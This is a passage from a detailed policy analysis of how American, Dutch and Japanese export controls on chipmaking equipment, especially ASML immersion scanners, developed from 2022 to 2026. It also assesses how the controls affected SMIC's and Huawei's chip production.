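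When the chip restrictions became public in September 2022, critics argued that Nvidia's Chinese customers would switch to Chinese rivals, which would help those rivals catch up. Allen agreed that a control on chips alone would have this effect, but he thought the rest of the rule would prevent it because Chinese chip designers would have no advanced factory to make their chips. If he was right, the chip controls made the equipment controls more important than they had been under the commission's plan. Yet the rule did not stop Chinese factories from buying the machine that the commission considered most important after EUV.

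The commission assumed that Commerce would raise the threshold for AI chips as chips improved. But according to Allen, the administration meant to hold its limits constant, so that the gap between the chips China could buy and those everyone else could buy would widen each year. This fit Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead.

### How the rule does on the commission's own test

The commission's test required controls to be targeted, to have a clear objective that accounted for how soon a competitor could build a substitute, and to be coordinated with allies.

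The rule is fairly well targeted. The entry for deposition tools is extremely specific, and the limits for fabs and AI chips are numerical. The targeting is weakest in the control on supplies to Chinese toolmakers, which doesn't distinguish between a machine for 7 nm chips and one for chips from the 1980s.

The test also included "smaller repercussions on U.S. industry". The commission's plan put most of the initial cost on ASML and Nikon, but BIS's rule put it on Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Nvidia. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) warned that controls on tools could impose significant costs on American and partner firms and might slow the industry's progress worldwide. It added that the US government lacked the institutions and expertise to weigh such effects fully. The government did offer the chip industry something in return, the $52.7 billion that Congress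 had just approved for American chip research, manufacturing and training in the CHIPS and Science Act. That fits the commission's principle of combining restrictions with investment.

On the second part of the test, BIS published no estimate of how long China would need to replace American tools, and the commission had published none for scanners. Outside estimates varied widely. CSIS quotes ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, as saying in 2021 that export controls would lead China to make all the equipment itself within 15 years. Tudor Brown, a former director of SMIC, thought the controls would slow China by two to five years. Both men had business reasons to dislike export controls. The Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that a self-sufficient national chip supply chain would cost $1 trillion, which suggests that China would find the tools harder to replace.

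BIS did, however, address the problem that the test identifies. It tried to lengthen the time China would need to develop its own tools by denying American components to Chinese toolmakers. Allen considered the American lead in these components the most durable advantage that the rule used. The rule is stronger than the proposal here, because the commission had asked for such protection only for EUV. But the control is too broad to satisfy the first part of the test.

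The rule fails most of the third part. BIS described the chip control as a "new unilateral" measure and promised to replace it if an international body adopted an equivalent. The commission's wording offers a partial defence, because the test requires coordination only with allies that can make the same technology, and the *Blueprint for Action* accepts controls on key components "that only the United States" produces. Some of the deposition tools may qualify. But the control on advanced fabs covers every item under US jurisdiction, and Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with American firms in deposition and etching.

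### The case for acting first

The administration consulted its allies before October 2022, but according to CSIS the talks were inconclusive, and officials later admitted they had no commitments. Allen and Benson (2023), in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, call the decision to go ahead "a major diplomatic gamble". The administration took it because Chinese capabilities were advancing quickly and it wanted to move fast.

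Supporters of the rule thought waiting was risky because negotiations over such severe measures would have been long, and China would have used the time to prepare and to divide the allies. The United States still led in several kinds of equipment and could lose that lead. Officials also remembered Huawei's stockpiling, and wanted to show the allies that American firms would bear some of the cost.

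The argument from surprise is weaker than it sounds. Allen reported that Chinese firms had expected broader controls and were already buying equipment far faster than market demand could explain. The sudden action ended that buying of American tools earlier than it would otherwise have ended, but it did not stop Chinese firms from stockpiling immersion scanners.

Officials said in briefings that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, was confident that allies would join before foreign firms could develop equivalents of the American products. By November he was working to persuade the allies and expected to add further controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Expects to Expand Export Controls on China, Recruit Allies*.

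### What the critics answered

Critics doubted that diplomacy would move fast enough. War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* says that China could not replace American technology in the short term, but that foreign firms would have a strong commercial incentive to do so if their governments imposed no similar controls. CSIS reports similar worries in the industry, including that American firms could lose customers within a few years as foreign manufacturers designed out American technology.

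The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2020) had already argued that a country can usefully control a product alone only if the product gives a military or intelligence advantage and is not widely available elsewhere. Otherwise the control encourages other countries to make the product, and the target gets it anyway. By this standard, the case for acting alone was strongest for the most specialised American tools and weakest for ordinary etching and deposition machines that Tokyo Electron could also supply.

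Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, contrasts the October 2022 rule with the controls on Russia that February, when the United States and 37 other governments jointly restricted high-tech exports. He expected the China controls to have an effect but thought the United States could not succeed alone. Coordinating controls on Russia was much easier, however. CSIS attributes the allies' unity to the shock of an invasion on European soil and notes that they disagreed about how serious and immediate a threat China posed.

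Allies also faced a legal obstacle to following the American example. In the interview *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, Wolf, a former head of export administration at Commerce, explains that since the 1990s controls had focused on items with an identifiable link to weapons and had deliberately not singled out countries. Allies' laws still relied almost entirely on lists of such items, and a control on everything going into a particular type of Chinese factory did not fit that system. The commission's proposal fitted it better because a government can put a named machine on a list.

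The critics were right, and the administration agreed, that the controls would weaken without the allies. The two sides disagreed over whether moving first made allied cooperation more or less likely. CSIS reports that some foreign observers thought a shared set of principles would have persuaded allies more easily than an American decision. But Washington could hardly have asked the Dutch to give up scanner sales while Applied Materials and Lam Research sold freely to the same fabs. The Dutch and Japanese governments reached a deal with Washington within four months, as the administration had hoped, but the talks had begun before the rule and might have succeeded without it.

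For immersion scanners, the United States lost little in the short run by acting before its allies. Under the commission's plan, ASML and Nikon would also have kept selling while the governments negotiated, and American toolmakers would have kept selling their own equipment. Acting alone would have been the worse choice only if it had offended the allies enough to delay an agreement.

By 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who led BIS under President Trump, was much less patient with the allies. He said the United States was "done with" multilateral talks and structured dialogues and should be forceful with its allies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek Massive Increase in China Penalties* (2025). A month earlier, in written testimony for his Senate confirmation, he had called diplomacy and international cooperation an important part of effective export controls.

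## What did the Netherlands and Japan agree to, and when?

The Netherlands and Japan reached an unpublished understanding with the United States in late January 2023 to restrict exports of advanced scanners to China and stop their companies from supplying the kinds of tools that American firms could no longer sell there. Japan's new controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch controls in September, and both governments added to them in 2024 and 2025. Neither government announced a presumption of denial, the commission's main request.

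### An understanding without a published text

Officials suggested to Allen and Benson that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because the three governments still had details to work out. All three kept quiet about what they had agreed, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, warned in an interview quoted by Allen and Goldston that "China won't just swallow this".

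People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the agreement included restricting exports of advanced lithography equipment and preventing backfilling, the sale to China of substitutes for the American tools it had lost. Allen and Benson thought China would probably need decades to replace those tools alone, but only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese firms had stayed out of some of these product lines because American competitors dominated them, but a large Chinese market without those competitors might have made the research worth paying for.

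Allen and Benson had to infer the rest. They concluded that the three governments had probably drawn the line at EUV and ArF immersion scanners. One reason was that the Dutch were already withholding EUV scanners, so a new agreement had to go further. Another was the commission's final report, which they quoted at length. BIS had set its limit for logic chips at 16 nm, and the commission had already recommended withholding those two kinds of scanner to constrain production at that node. Their use of the report shows that well-informed analysts treated it as a guide to American aims, but it doesn't show that the negotiators used it.

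The inference was only partly right. The Dutch government did restrict immersion scanners, but at first only the most accurate ones.

The agreement also came later than the commission had wanted. Under its draft executive order, the allies would have met by the end of August 2021, about 17 months before the agreement.

The Dutch had reasons to agree besides American pressure. In an internal memo in October 2020, the defence ministry concluded that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO member would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The memo also mentioned an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, so it is hard to separate the ministry's own judgement from Washington's.

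### The Dutch limit of 1.50 nanometres

The Dutch government gave the first details on 8 March 2023. ASML told investors in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it would need licences for its most advanced immersion scanners, but that the rules would take time to become law. The government published the rules on 30 June in the Staatscourant, its official gazette, as the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). From 1 September 2023, they prohibited exports of listed chipmaking equipment without a licence.

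Under the regulation, a scanner that uses light of 193 nm or longer needs a licence only if it can print features of 45 nm or less and its overlay is 1.50 nm or better.

The limit of 45 nm is the same as in the older international control, but the Dutch lowered k1 in the formula from 0.35, which had exempted immersion scanners, to 0.25:

0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

This closes the loophole that Khan and Flynn pointed out in 2020. It also leaves out ArF scanners that work without water. Their numerical aperture can't exceed 1, so their calculated resolution can't be finer than 48 nm.

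The new formula alone would have covered practically every modern immersion scanner, as the commission's proposal did, but the overlay condition narrows it. Overlay is the accuracy with which a scanner lines up a new pattern with one already on the wafer. The regulation uses "dedicated chuck overlay", which applies when the same scanner prints both patterns. This is easier than aligning patterns printed by two different scanners, for which ASML quotes 2.5 nm on its NXT:1980Fi.

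Overlay, which is how accurately a scanner lines up each pass with the last, is a sensible way to rank immersion scanners because they all face the same optical limit on a single exposure and multiple patterning depends on that alignment. The commission had not offered a way to rank them.

In practice, the limit covered the NXT:2000i and later models, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). The NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i still needed no Dutch export license, although a fab can make advanced chips on the NXT:1980i with extra lithography passes.

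The regulation also covers three kinds of deposition tool and the pellicles that protect the masks in EUV scanners. For all these items, it covers specially designed parts, software and the technical information needed to use them. The commission had asked for controls on parts only for EUV machines.

An exporter must tell the Dutch customs authority where the machine is going and who will use it. Customs may ask for the sales contract and a statement of the intended use. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, and can revoke it for reasons of foreign or security policy. The government expected 24 applications at first and then 20 a year.

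### Why neither country named China

The Dutch regulation applies to every export from the European Union's customs territory and does not mention China, so ASML also needs a licence to send an NXT:2000i to Taiwan or the United States. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the measure "country-neutral". The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, had said in April that officials would judge each application on the product, its use, the end user and the destination.

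The neutral wording may have made Chinese retaliation less likely, but it also reflects how European export law works. The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document says it will not be directed against any state or group of states, and most European control lists follow Wassenaar. German officials told CSIS that restricting a particular country would require sanctions, which all EU governments must agree to.

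Japan took the same approach. In March 2023 it announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment that no international list covered, and it began enforcing them in July. The industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan did "not have one particular country in mind". In July, Reuters reported that Japan would not presume that export license applications should be denied.

Both allies published their plans months before enforcing them, and Chinese firms used that time to stockpile equipment. The early notice ruled out the surprise that American officials had valued in October 2022.

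### The United States reaches for the NXT:1980i

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) itself closed a gap left by the Dutch limit. Its rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), took effect on 17 November and set the de minimis threshold at zero for a group of immersion scanners that included the NXT:1980i.

With a threshold of zero instead of the usual 25%, even a small American component could bring a scanner under US rules. ASML could no longer avoid the rules by buying fewer American parts, unless it stopped using them altogether.

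In practice, the new claim applied only to advanced fabs. ASML's *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) said the rule would affect "a limited number of fabs in China". Its chief executive, Peter Wennink, said on an earnings call that the 1980 was now "off limits" for a handful of fabs, but that ASML could "just ship" to the vast majority of its Chinese customers without a licence, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Says New US Chip Controls Will Affect More of Its Equipment* (2023).

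Exporters had asked BIS to publish a list of the advanced fabs. Without one, each company would have to investigate its own customers, and competitors might reach different answers. BIS did not publish a full list. It said it would add fabs and other organisations to the Entity List as it identified them, but exporters would still have to make their own checks. Wennink said ASML had "been informed" that only a handful of fabs counted, so officials seem to have given it some private guidance.

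BIS also changed parts of the October 2022 rule that had drawn complaints:

- It dropped one of the eleven deposition tools, the one that lays a thin film of cobalt on a chip's wiring. A commenter had pointed out that the description also covered tools that fabs had used for more than a decade to make much older chips.
- It agreed that the control on supplies to Chinese toolmakers was too broad, and limited it to goods on the Commerce Control List.
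- It revised the restriction on US persons to interfere less with Americans who worked for companies based in closely allied countries.

Many commenters objected that BIS should have secured allied agreement first. BIS replied that the security concerns were urgent enough to justify acting while it waited for the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt the controls. Adoption was unlikely, because Russia held a veto. BIS could more realistically expect the few countries that make the equipment to add it to their own control lists. The October 2023 rule gave them a reason to do so, because the zero threshold would stop applying to a scanner once the exporting country had listed it.

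### The licences that the public knows about

Governments rarely announce decisions on individual licences, so there is little evidence of how the Dutch applied their rule. The clearest case became public on 1 January 2024, when ASML disclosed in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of a licence for 2023 shipments of the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The revocation affected a small number of customers in China.

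These were among ASML's best immersion scanners and cost €80–90 million each, according to DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024). DutchNews also cites Bloomberg as reporting that the Dutch acted under pressure from the US government.

The case suggests that the Dutch government did not begin with a presumption of denial. It had licensed sales to Chinese customers of machines well within the scope of the new controls, then reversed its decision on some of those sales. DutchNews also refers to a formal ban on exporting the two models to China from 1 January 2024. The regulation contains no such ban, so the government more likely changed its licensing policy. Perhaps the existing licence covered only 2023 and the government did not intend to issue another.

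Allen and Goldston write that the Dutch government "allegedly declined" to renew ASML's licence to service its machines in China and supply spare parts. If so, the Dutch went further than the commission, which had not explicitly asked for limits on servicing immersion scanners.

### The Dutch take over the NXT:1980i

On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own control to scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) took effect the next day. The new trade minister, Reinette Klever, said technological advances had increased the security risks of exporting this equipment.

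The extension covered the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explained that the company would apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to export these machines. ASML called this a "technical change" and expected no effect on its finances.

For sales to advanced fabs, the main change was that ASML now needed a Dutch licence instead of the American one it had needed since November 2023. But the Dutch control applies to the machine regardless of the buyer, so sales to Chinese fabs making older chips required a licence for the first time. ASML presumably expected the Dutch government to approve most of those sales, since it did not warn investors of a loss.

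The Dutch government expected nine licence applications at first and five a year afterwards. These figures would be very low if each machine needed its own application, so a single licence can probably cover several machines and customers, as the licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i did.

The Dutch government gained control over its own exports. It could now decide whether a Chinese fab got an NXT:1980i, and could weigh Dutch interests in doing so. The United States gave up a direct claim over these scanners, but the new control covered more buyers.

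### The December 2024 rule and the exemption for allies

BIS applied the same method more widely on 2 December 2024, when it claimed jurisdiction over certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment containing any US-origin chip. It exempted countries with equivalent controls of their own, including the Netherlands and Japan.

South Korea was not exempt, because American officials judged that it had no equivalent controls. US rules therefore applied to South Korean toolmakers even when they shipped from South Korea. The rule also restricted South Korean high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use. South Korea might later gain an exemption by adopting matching controls.

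The two American rules added a consequence for an ally that did nothing, which the commission's plan had lacked. An ally could either control its own exports or accept American control over them.

The threat may weaken with time. Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce official, argued in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Wolf, 2024) that foreign manufacturers can eventually remove American parts and stop using American software and tools, so even a zero threshold would be effective mainly in the short term. The December rule makes it harder to avoid American technology, because a toolmaker would have to find chips made without American equipment.

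### Inspection tools, upgrades and software

Both allies announced further controls in January 2025. The Dutch measure, published on 15 January as the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), took effect on 1 April. It added more deposition and cleaning tools, as well as several items that help a fab get more out of its scanners:

- inspection systems that can find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned wafers
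- certain measurement systems that check alignment to within 0.5 nm
- equipment that increases the number of wafers a controlled scanner can process per hour by at least 1%
- software that calculates corrections to the masks for deep ultraviolet lithography

These additions make sense for a country that can't take back the scanners it already sold. A fab that relies on multiple patterning needs precise measurements and many scanner hours, and the limit on upgrades makes it harder for Chinese fabs to make up for those hours with faster machines. The mask software helps lower k1 in the resolution formula. The commission had mentioned none of these items.

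Japan added scanning electron microscopes and technology for gate-all-around transistors to its export controls in September 2024. These transistors are a newer design in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. On 17 January 2025, Japan announced plans to add 21 more items, including advanced chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry accused "certain countries" of abusing export controls to suppress its chip industry.

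### Which legal powers the allies had

The commission worried that many allies could not impose export controls on their own, and it wanted American diplomats to press them to pass new laws. But the Netherlands and Japan did not need new laws for their export control lists.

The Dutch used Article 9 of the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Article 9 lets a member state require licences for unlisted goods on grounds of public security or human rights. Dutch law already let the trade minister do this by ministerial order, although ASML had believed parliament would have to pass new legislation. Allen and Benson had expected the government to rely on a different article, about weapons of mass destruction. Public security was a broader basis because the minister did not have to show that a particular scanner would contribute to a nuclear weapon.

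Japan used its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which allows controls on exports that could obstruct "the maintenance of international peace and security".

The allies did lack most of the other powers that the United States had used in October 2022. This table draws on Allen and Goldston's survey:

| Type of control | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed items | Yes, including items on no international list | Yes, including items on no international list | Yes, including items on no international list |
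| Named buyers | Entity List, which includes chip and AI firms | None, apart from EU sanctions | A list concerned mainly with weapons of mass destruction |
| End use | Includes advanced chip production | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses and cyber-surveillance | Weapons of mass destruction |
| Services by citizens and companies | Includes support for advanced fabs | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction |
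| Goods made abroad | Foreign direct product rule | No real equivalent | No real equivalent |

In principle the allies could have stretched their rules on weapons of mass destruction to cover help for advanced fabs, as BIS had done, but Wolf testified that none was willing to.

These gaps matter most for equipment that isn't on a list. An American company needs a licence to sell an ordinary etching tool to an advanced Chinese fab. A Japanese company can sell and service a similar tool without one if the tool is not on Japan's list and is outside US jurisdiction. Wolf warned that such differences threatened to undermine the policy over time.

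An export control list also works poorly if companies can move production abroad. In 2019 Japan required individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Moving scanner production would be much harder, but companies might be able to move production of simpler tools and parts.

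Wolf's advice in 2024 was close to the commission's in 2021. He wanted the United States to help its allies get broader legal powers and more staff. But he thought they first needed to be convinced that the controls served their own security. At conferences abroad he met people who assumed Washington wanted to help American companies, or who saw no connection between memory chips and weapons. One comment he reported was "North Korea is a threat. China is a market."

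The Netherlands also tried to spread its controls within Europe. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government said other EU members could copy its list, but doubted they would do so at once, because few countries had this equipment. In November 2025 the EU added scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or better, the Dutch limit from 2023, to its common list. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) kept the extension to scanners between 1.50 and 2.40 nm, which covers the NXT:1980i, as a purely Dutch measure.

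### One scanner, two Chinese factories

To see how these rules differ, suppose two Chinese-owned fabs each order an NXT:1980i scanner from ASML. One fab makes 14 nm processors, and the other makes only 28 nm chips for cars. Both scanners ship from the Netherlands, and American parts make up less than 25% of the value of each.

| Date | Fab making 14 nm chips | Fab making only 28 nm chips |
|---|---|---|
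| March 2021, if governments had adopted the proposal | Refused | Refused |
| October 2022 | No licence needed, but Americans may not help to install or service the machine | No licence needed |
| September 2023 | No Dutch licence needed | No licence needed |
| November 2023 | US licence needed, with refusal almost certain | No licence needed |
| September 2024 | Dutch licence needed, with refusal likely | Dutch licence needed, with approval likely |
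| April 2025 | As before, with a licence also needed for speed upgrades | As before, with a licence also needed for speed upgrades |

Under the commission's proposal, neither fab could have bought the equipment, because the controls were based on what the machine could do. In reality, ASML needed no licence for either sale in March 2021.

The October 2022 US rule changed little for ASML, which said in its initial assessment that the restrictions did "not amend the rules governing lithography equipment" it shipped from the Netherlands (ASML, 2022). The first Dutch regulation did not cover ASML's NXT:1980i, because the machine does not align chip layers accurately enough to meet the regulation's overlay condition.

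The 14 nm fab could still buy the scanner for more than a year after October 2022, even though American firms needed a licence to sell the fab almost anything. The United States ended these sales in November 2023 without waiting for the Dutch. The 28 nm fab could keep buying freely until September 2024.

The outcomes in the last two rows are estimates, because the Dutch have not published their licensing policy and both fabs are hypothetical. Approval for the 28 nm fab seems likely mainly because ASML expected the change to have no financial effect.

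The example also assumes that the second fab is honest. One commenter told BIS that Chinese chipmakers sometimes resold equipment, or even a whole production line, to companies making military products. BIS acknowledged the concern but answered that such transfers already needed authorisation and that suppliers usually had staff on site. Those employees might well notice a missing scanner, but they would find it harder to tell that a fab had begun using its existing scanner for more advanced chips.

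### How this differs from a common presumption of denial

The commission wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to follow one policy, so that all three would treat a Chinese fab the same way. By early 2025 they had broadly similar lists of controlled equipment but decided on export licenses differently. The United States applied a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned advanced fabs. ASML had said in 2023 that the Dutch would decide case by case, and Japan had reportedly declined to adopt a presumption of denial.

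These labels may exaggerate the difference for the best scanners. As Allen and Benson pointed out, the Dutch government could change its policy from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without publishing the change. After the revocation, the Dutch may have been refusing the NXT:2000i and later models to Chinese fabs almost as consistently as the commission had wanted. If so, a later cabinet could relax the policy without changing the regulation.

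The gap was much larger for other immersion scanners. Older models with an overlay worse than 2.40 nm, such as the NXT:1965i, needed no Dutch licence, and they became part of the dispute in 2026. The NXT:1980i needed a licence, but Dutch officials could approve it for a fab that made car chips. Under the commission's proposal, they would normally have refused the same order because the fab was in China.

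## Have the controls slowed Chinese chipmaking as the commission expected?

The controls have kept China from the leading edge of chipmaking, but SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips in quantity, and China's production of less advanced chips has grown. The commission expected China to struggle to build cutting-edge fabs and to lose ground in chips just behind the leading edge as its equipment became harder to repair. It also wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead.

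Governments never adopted the whole proposal, which makes the commission's forecast harder to test. The Dutch have withheld EUV scanners since 2019, so the evidence on EUV is a fair test. But Chinese fabs could still buy many immersion scanners, which the commission also wanted to withhold. If SMIC succeeded with those machines, that is evidence against the policy governments chose more than against the commission's forecast.

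### China bought more machines

The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales figures from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron for their fiscal years 2022 to 2024. In 2024 these five companies earned $38 billion from factories in China, or 39% of their worldwide revenue. This was 66% more than in 2022, which implies about $23 billion and a share of about 25% that year. The 2024 total presumably includes sales to foreign-owned plants in China, but 69% of it (about $26 billion) came from Chinese state-owned companies.

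The change was largest for ASML's immersion scanners:

| Share of ASML's machines sold to China, by number | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry (non-immersion) scanners | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

A share can rise because other customers are buying less, so the number of machines matters too. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024, and the American Enterprise Institute estimates that close to 90 of them went to China for $5–7 billion. China accounted for only 36% of ASML's revenue that year, because the EUV machines it cannot buy are much more expensive.

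The controls affected which machines China bought. Between 2023 and 2024, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero, while orders for the less accurate NXT:1980i, which can still make 7 nm chips, nearly tripled.

Fabs probably placed many of these orders to stockpile machines they did not yet need, because they expected a later rule to block the sale. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen cites toolmakers' statements to investors. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, said Chinese orders would probably fall because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. A Lam Research executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers the following month. Allen concludes that many of the machines were probably still waiting to be installed.

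Sales figures are therefore a poor guide to how many chips China was making at the time. Stockpiling also delays the effect of a control, because a fab with spare scanners can expand for years after the sales stop. China's share of ASML's sales had dropped to about 16% by the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The drop is consistent with Chinese fabs using up their stock, but stricter licensing or faster growth in ASML's other markets would also lower China's share.

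### Better chips without EUV

SMIC has released three versions of its 7 nm process. The first, N+1, appeared in 2022. Huawei used the second, N+2, for the Kirin 9000s, a phone processor it released in late 2023, and the third, N+3, for the later Kirin 9030.

Ahmad and Wagner used an electron microscope to compare cross-sections of SMIC's Kirin 9030 and the Helio G99, a processor for budget phones that TSMC makes on its N6 process. N6 is an improved 7 nm process that uses EUV for some layers. The standard circuit blocks are 228 nm tall in SMIC's chip and 240 nm in TSMC's, and the transistor gates are 57 nm apart in both. A block with the same number of gates therefore takes up about 5% less area in SMIC's chip.

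According to Notebookcheck, Ahmad and Wagner estimate densities of 113 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC's N+3 and 108 million for N6. So SMIC has matched the density of a process that uses some EUV without using any itself. But Ahmad and Wagner found that this took far more aggressive multiple patterning, and that N+3 does not match N6 on cost or maturity.

The Kirin 9030 is also much less efficient than the best foreign chips. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5, or more than five times the work per watt. That gap is due partly to Apple's chip design and partly to TSMC's newer process, so the comparison is a better measure of Huawei's phones than of SMIC's manufacturing.

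Calling SMIC's N+3 a 5 nm process would overstate how advanced it is. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found it "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. In April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute described SMIC's 5 nm process as still in development.

*绝境突围的麒麟芯片* (吕, 2026), a Chinese article on the Kirin chips, reports that He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, wrote that shrinking transistors beyond the 7 nm node requires EUV, which Huawei cannot obtain. She was promoting an alternative technique at the time, but her account fits the measurements. Huawei was one of the first customers for TSMC's 5 nm process before the American rules cut it off from TSMC in 2020. In 2026, its best Chinese-made processors were still on a 7 nm-class process.

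The alternative, which Huawei calls LogicFolding, is to spread a circuit over two layers of silicon and connect them vertically. Huawei introduced it in October 2026 in the Kirin 9050 Pro. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports a 55% gain in transistor density over the previous chip at the same process node. By Huawei's count, density rose from about 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. Ahmad and Wagner estimated only 113 million for the process behind the previous chip, but they presumably counted differently, so their figure is not comparable with Huawei's.

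Photographs of the new processor show two stacked dies (single pieces of silicon) of about 121 square millimetres each. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, cites an outside interpretation of the photographs, in which the logic die uses the N+3 process and the memory die uses the older N+2. If Huawei measures density by the area the stack takes up, SMIC has to make about twice as much silicon for roughly one and a half times as many transistors. Stacking can partly make up for the lack of EUV, but it uses more wafers, and the processor works only if both dies and the bond between them do.

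SMIC also makes these chips in large numbers. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026). Some of those products may contain simpler chips, but if half had a processor the size of the Kirin 9030 (about 140 square millimetres, or around 450 per wafer), SMIC would have needed more than 110,000 wafers even if every chip had worked.

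The commission's January 2021 draft said controls would make it hard for China to produce 7 nm or 5 nm chips at scale. In late 2026 this was still true of 5 nm chips but not of 7 nm chips, although SMIC made the latter with immersion scanners that the commission's proposal would have stopped it from buying.

### How many AI processors?

AI processors are larger than phone chips and need special memory, and estimates of how many China makes vary widely. The House Select Committee on the CCP collected several for Huawei's Ascend processors in 2025:

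- The US government expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000.
- Press reports gave the equivalent of 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's most powerful model at the time.
- Another analysis gave 800,000, falling to about 300,000 in 2026 if high-bandwidth memory remained scarce.

The highest estimate is a poor measure of Chinese manufacturing. The American Enterprise Institute also reports 800,000 shipments, but says that most of those processors used stockpiled wafers made by TSMC. Even 800,000 is small compared with the more than 14 million AI chips that American companies expected to deploy in the United States that year, many of them two to four times as powerful as the 910C.

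The American Enterprise Institute predicted that in 2026 China's immersion scanners would "almost certainly" be able to print the 1.6 million logic dies Huawei was aiming for. This is a forecast of capacity, so actual production could be lower. Each Ascend 910C processor contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for 800,000 of them.

The institute's reasoning starts with the speed of the machines. An NXT:1980Fi can print at least 275 wafers an hour. If it never stopped, it would make this many passes in a year:

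275 × 24 × 365 ≈ 2.4 million

The roughly 90 scanners that China bought in 2024 could then make about 217 million passes a year. The institute concludes that they could support several million 7 nm-class wafers, even with low yields.

Huawei's target would need only a small part of that capacity. If an AI die measures 650 square millimetres, about 80 fit on a wafer. If only 20% of them work, as in the worst estimate for SMIC's 5 nm process, SMIC would get 16 good dies per wafer and need 100,000 wafers for 1.6 million dies. At 100 immersion passes per wafer, which is probably too many, that would take 10 million passes, or about four scanners running nonstop. Scanners don't actually run nonstop, and SMIC also has to make phone chips, but the margin is very large.

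So a shortage of scanners probably does not limit China's output of AI processors. The House Select Committee points to high-bandwidth memory as one bottleneck. SMIC may also lack enough of the other tools for advanced production, where American controls are strictest. Many of the new scanners presumably went to fabs that make ordinary chips.

The committee found "limited expansion" in China's capacity to make advanced logic chips since 2020. The American Enterprise Institute estimates Chinese capacity at 1–2% of that of the United States and its partners. Both want stricter controls, but their evidence suggests that the existing ones have slowed Chinese chipmaking.

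### The factories that were supposed to deteriorate

Chinese chipmaking shows little sign of the damage that the commission expected at nodes just behind the leading edge. The House Select Committee found that China was gaining market share in chips from 40 nm down to just above 16 nm, and in older ones.

SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) attributes much of the growth to AI-related demand. SMIC's co-chief executive named power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, most of which do not need the company's best process. The record revenue is therefore better evidence of growth in SMIC's ordinary business than of progress at 7 nm.

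The prediction has not really been tested, because ASML was still servicing machines in China. One of the seven repair centres that ASML highlighted in its 2024 annual report is in China, and the House Select Committee cites news reports of a major upgrade to a centre in Beijing. American rules hindered this work to some extent. In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied for US licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to two fabs, SwaySure and SiEn, and the US had approved none of the applications that the committee examined. But ASML can send most of what it needs from the Netherlands without US permission.

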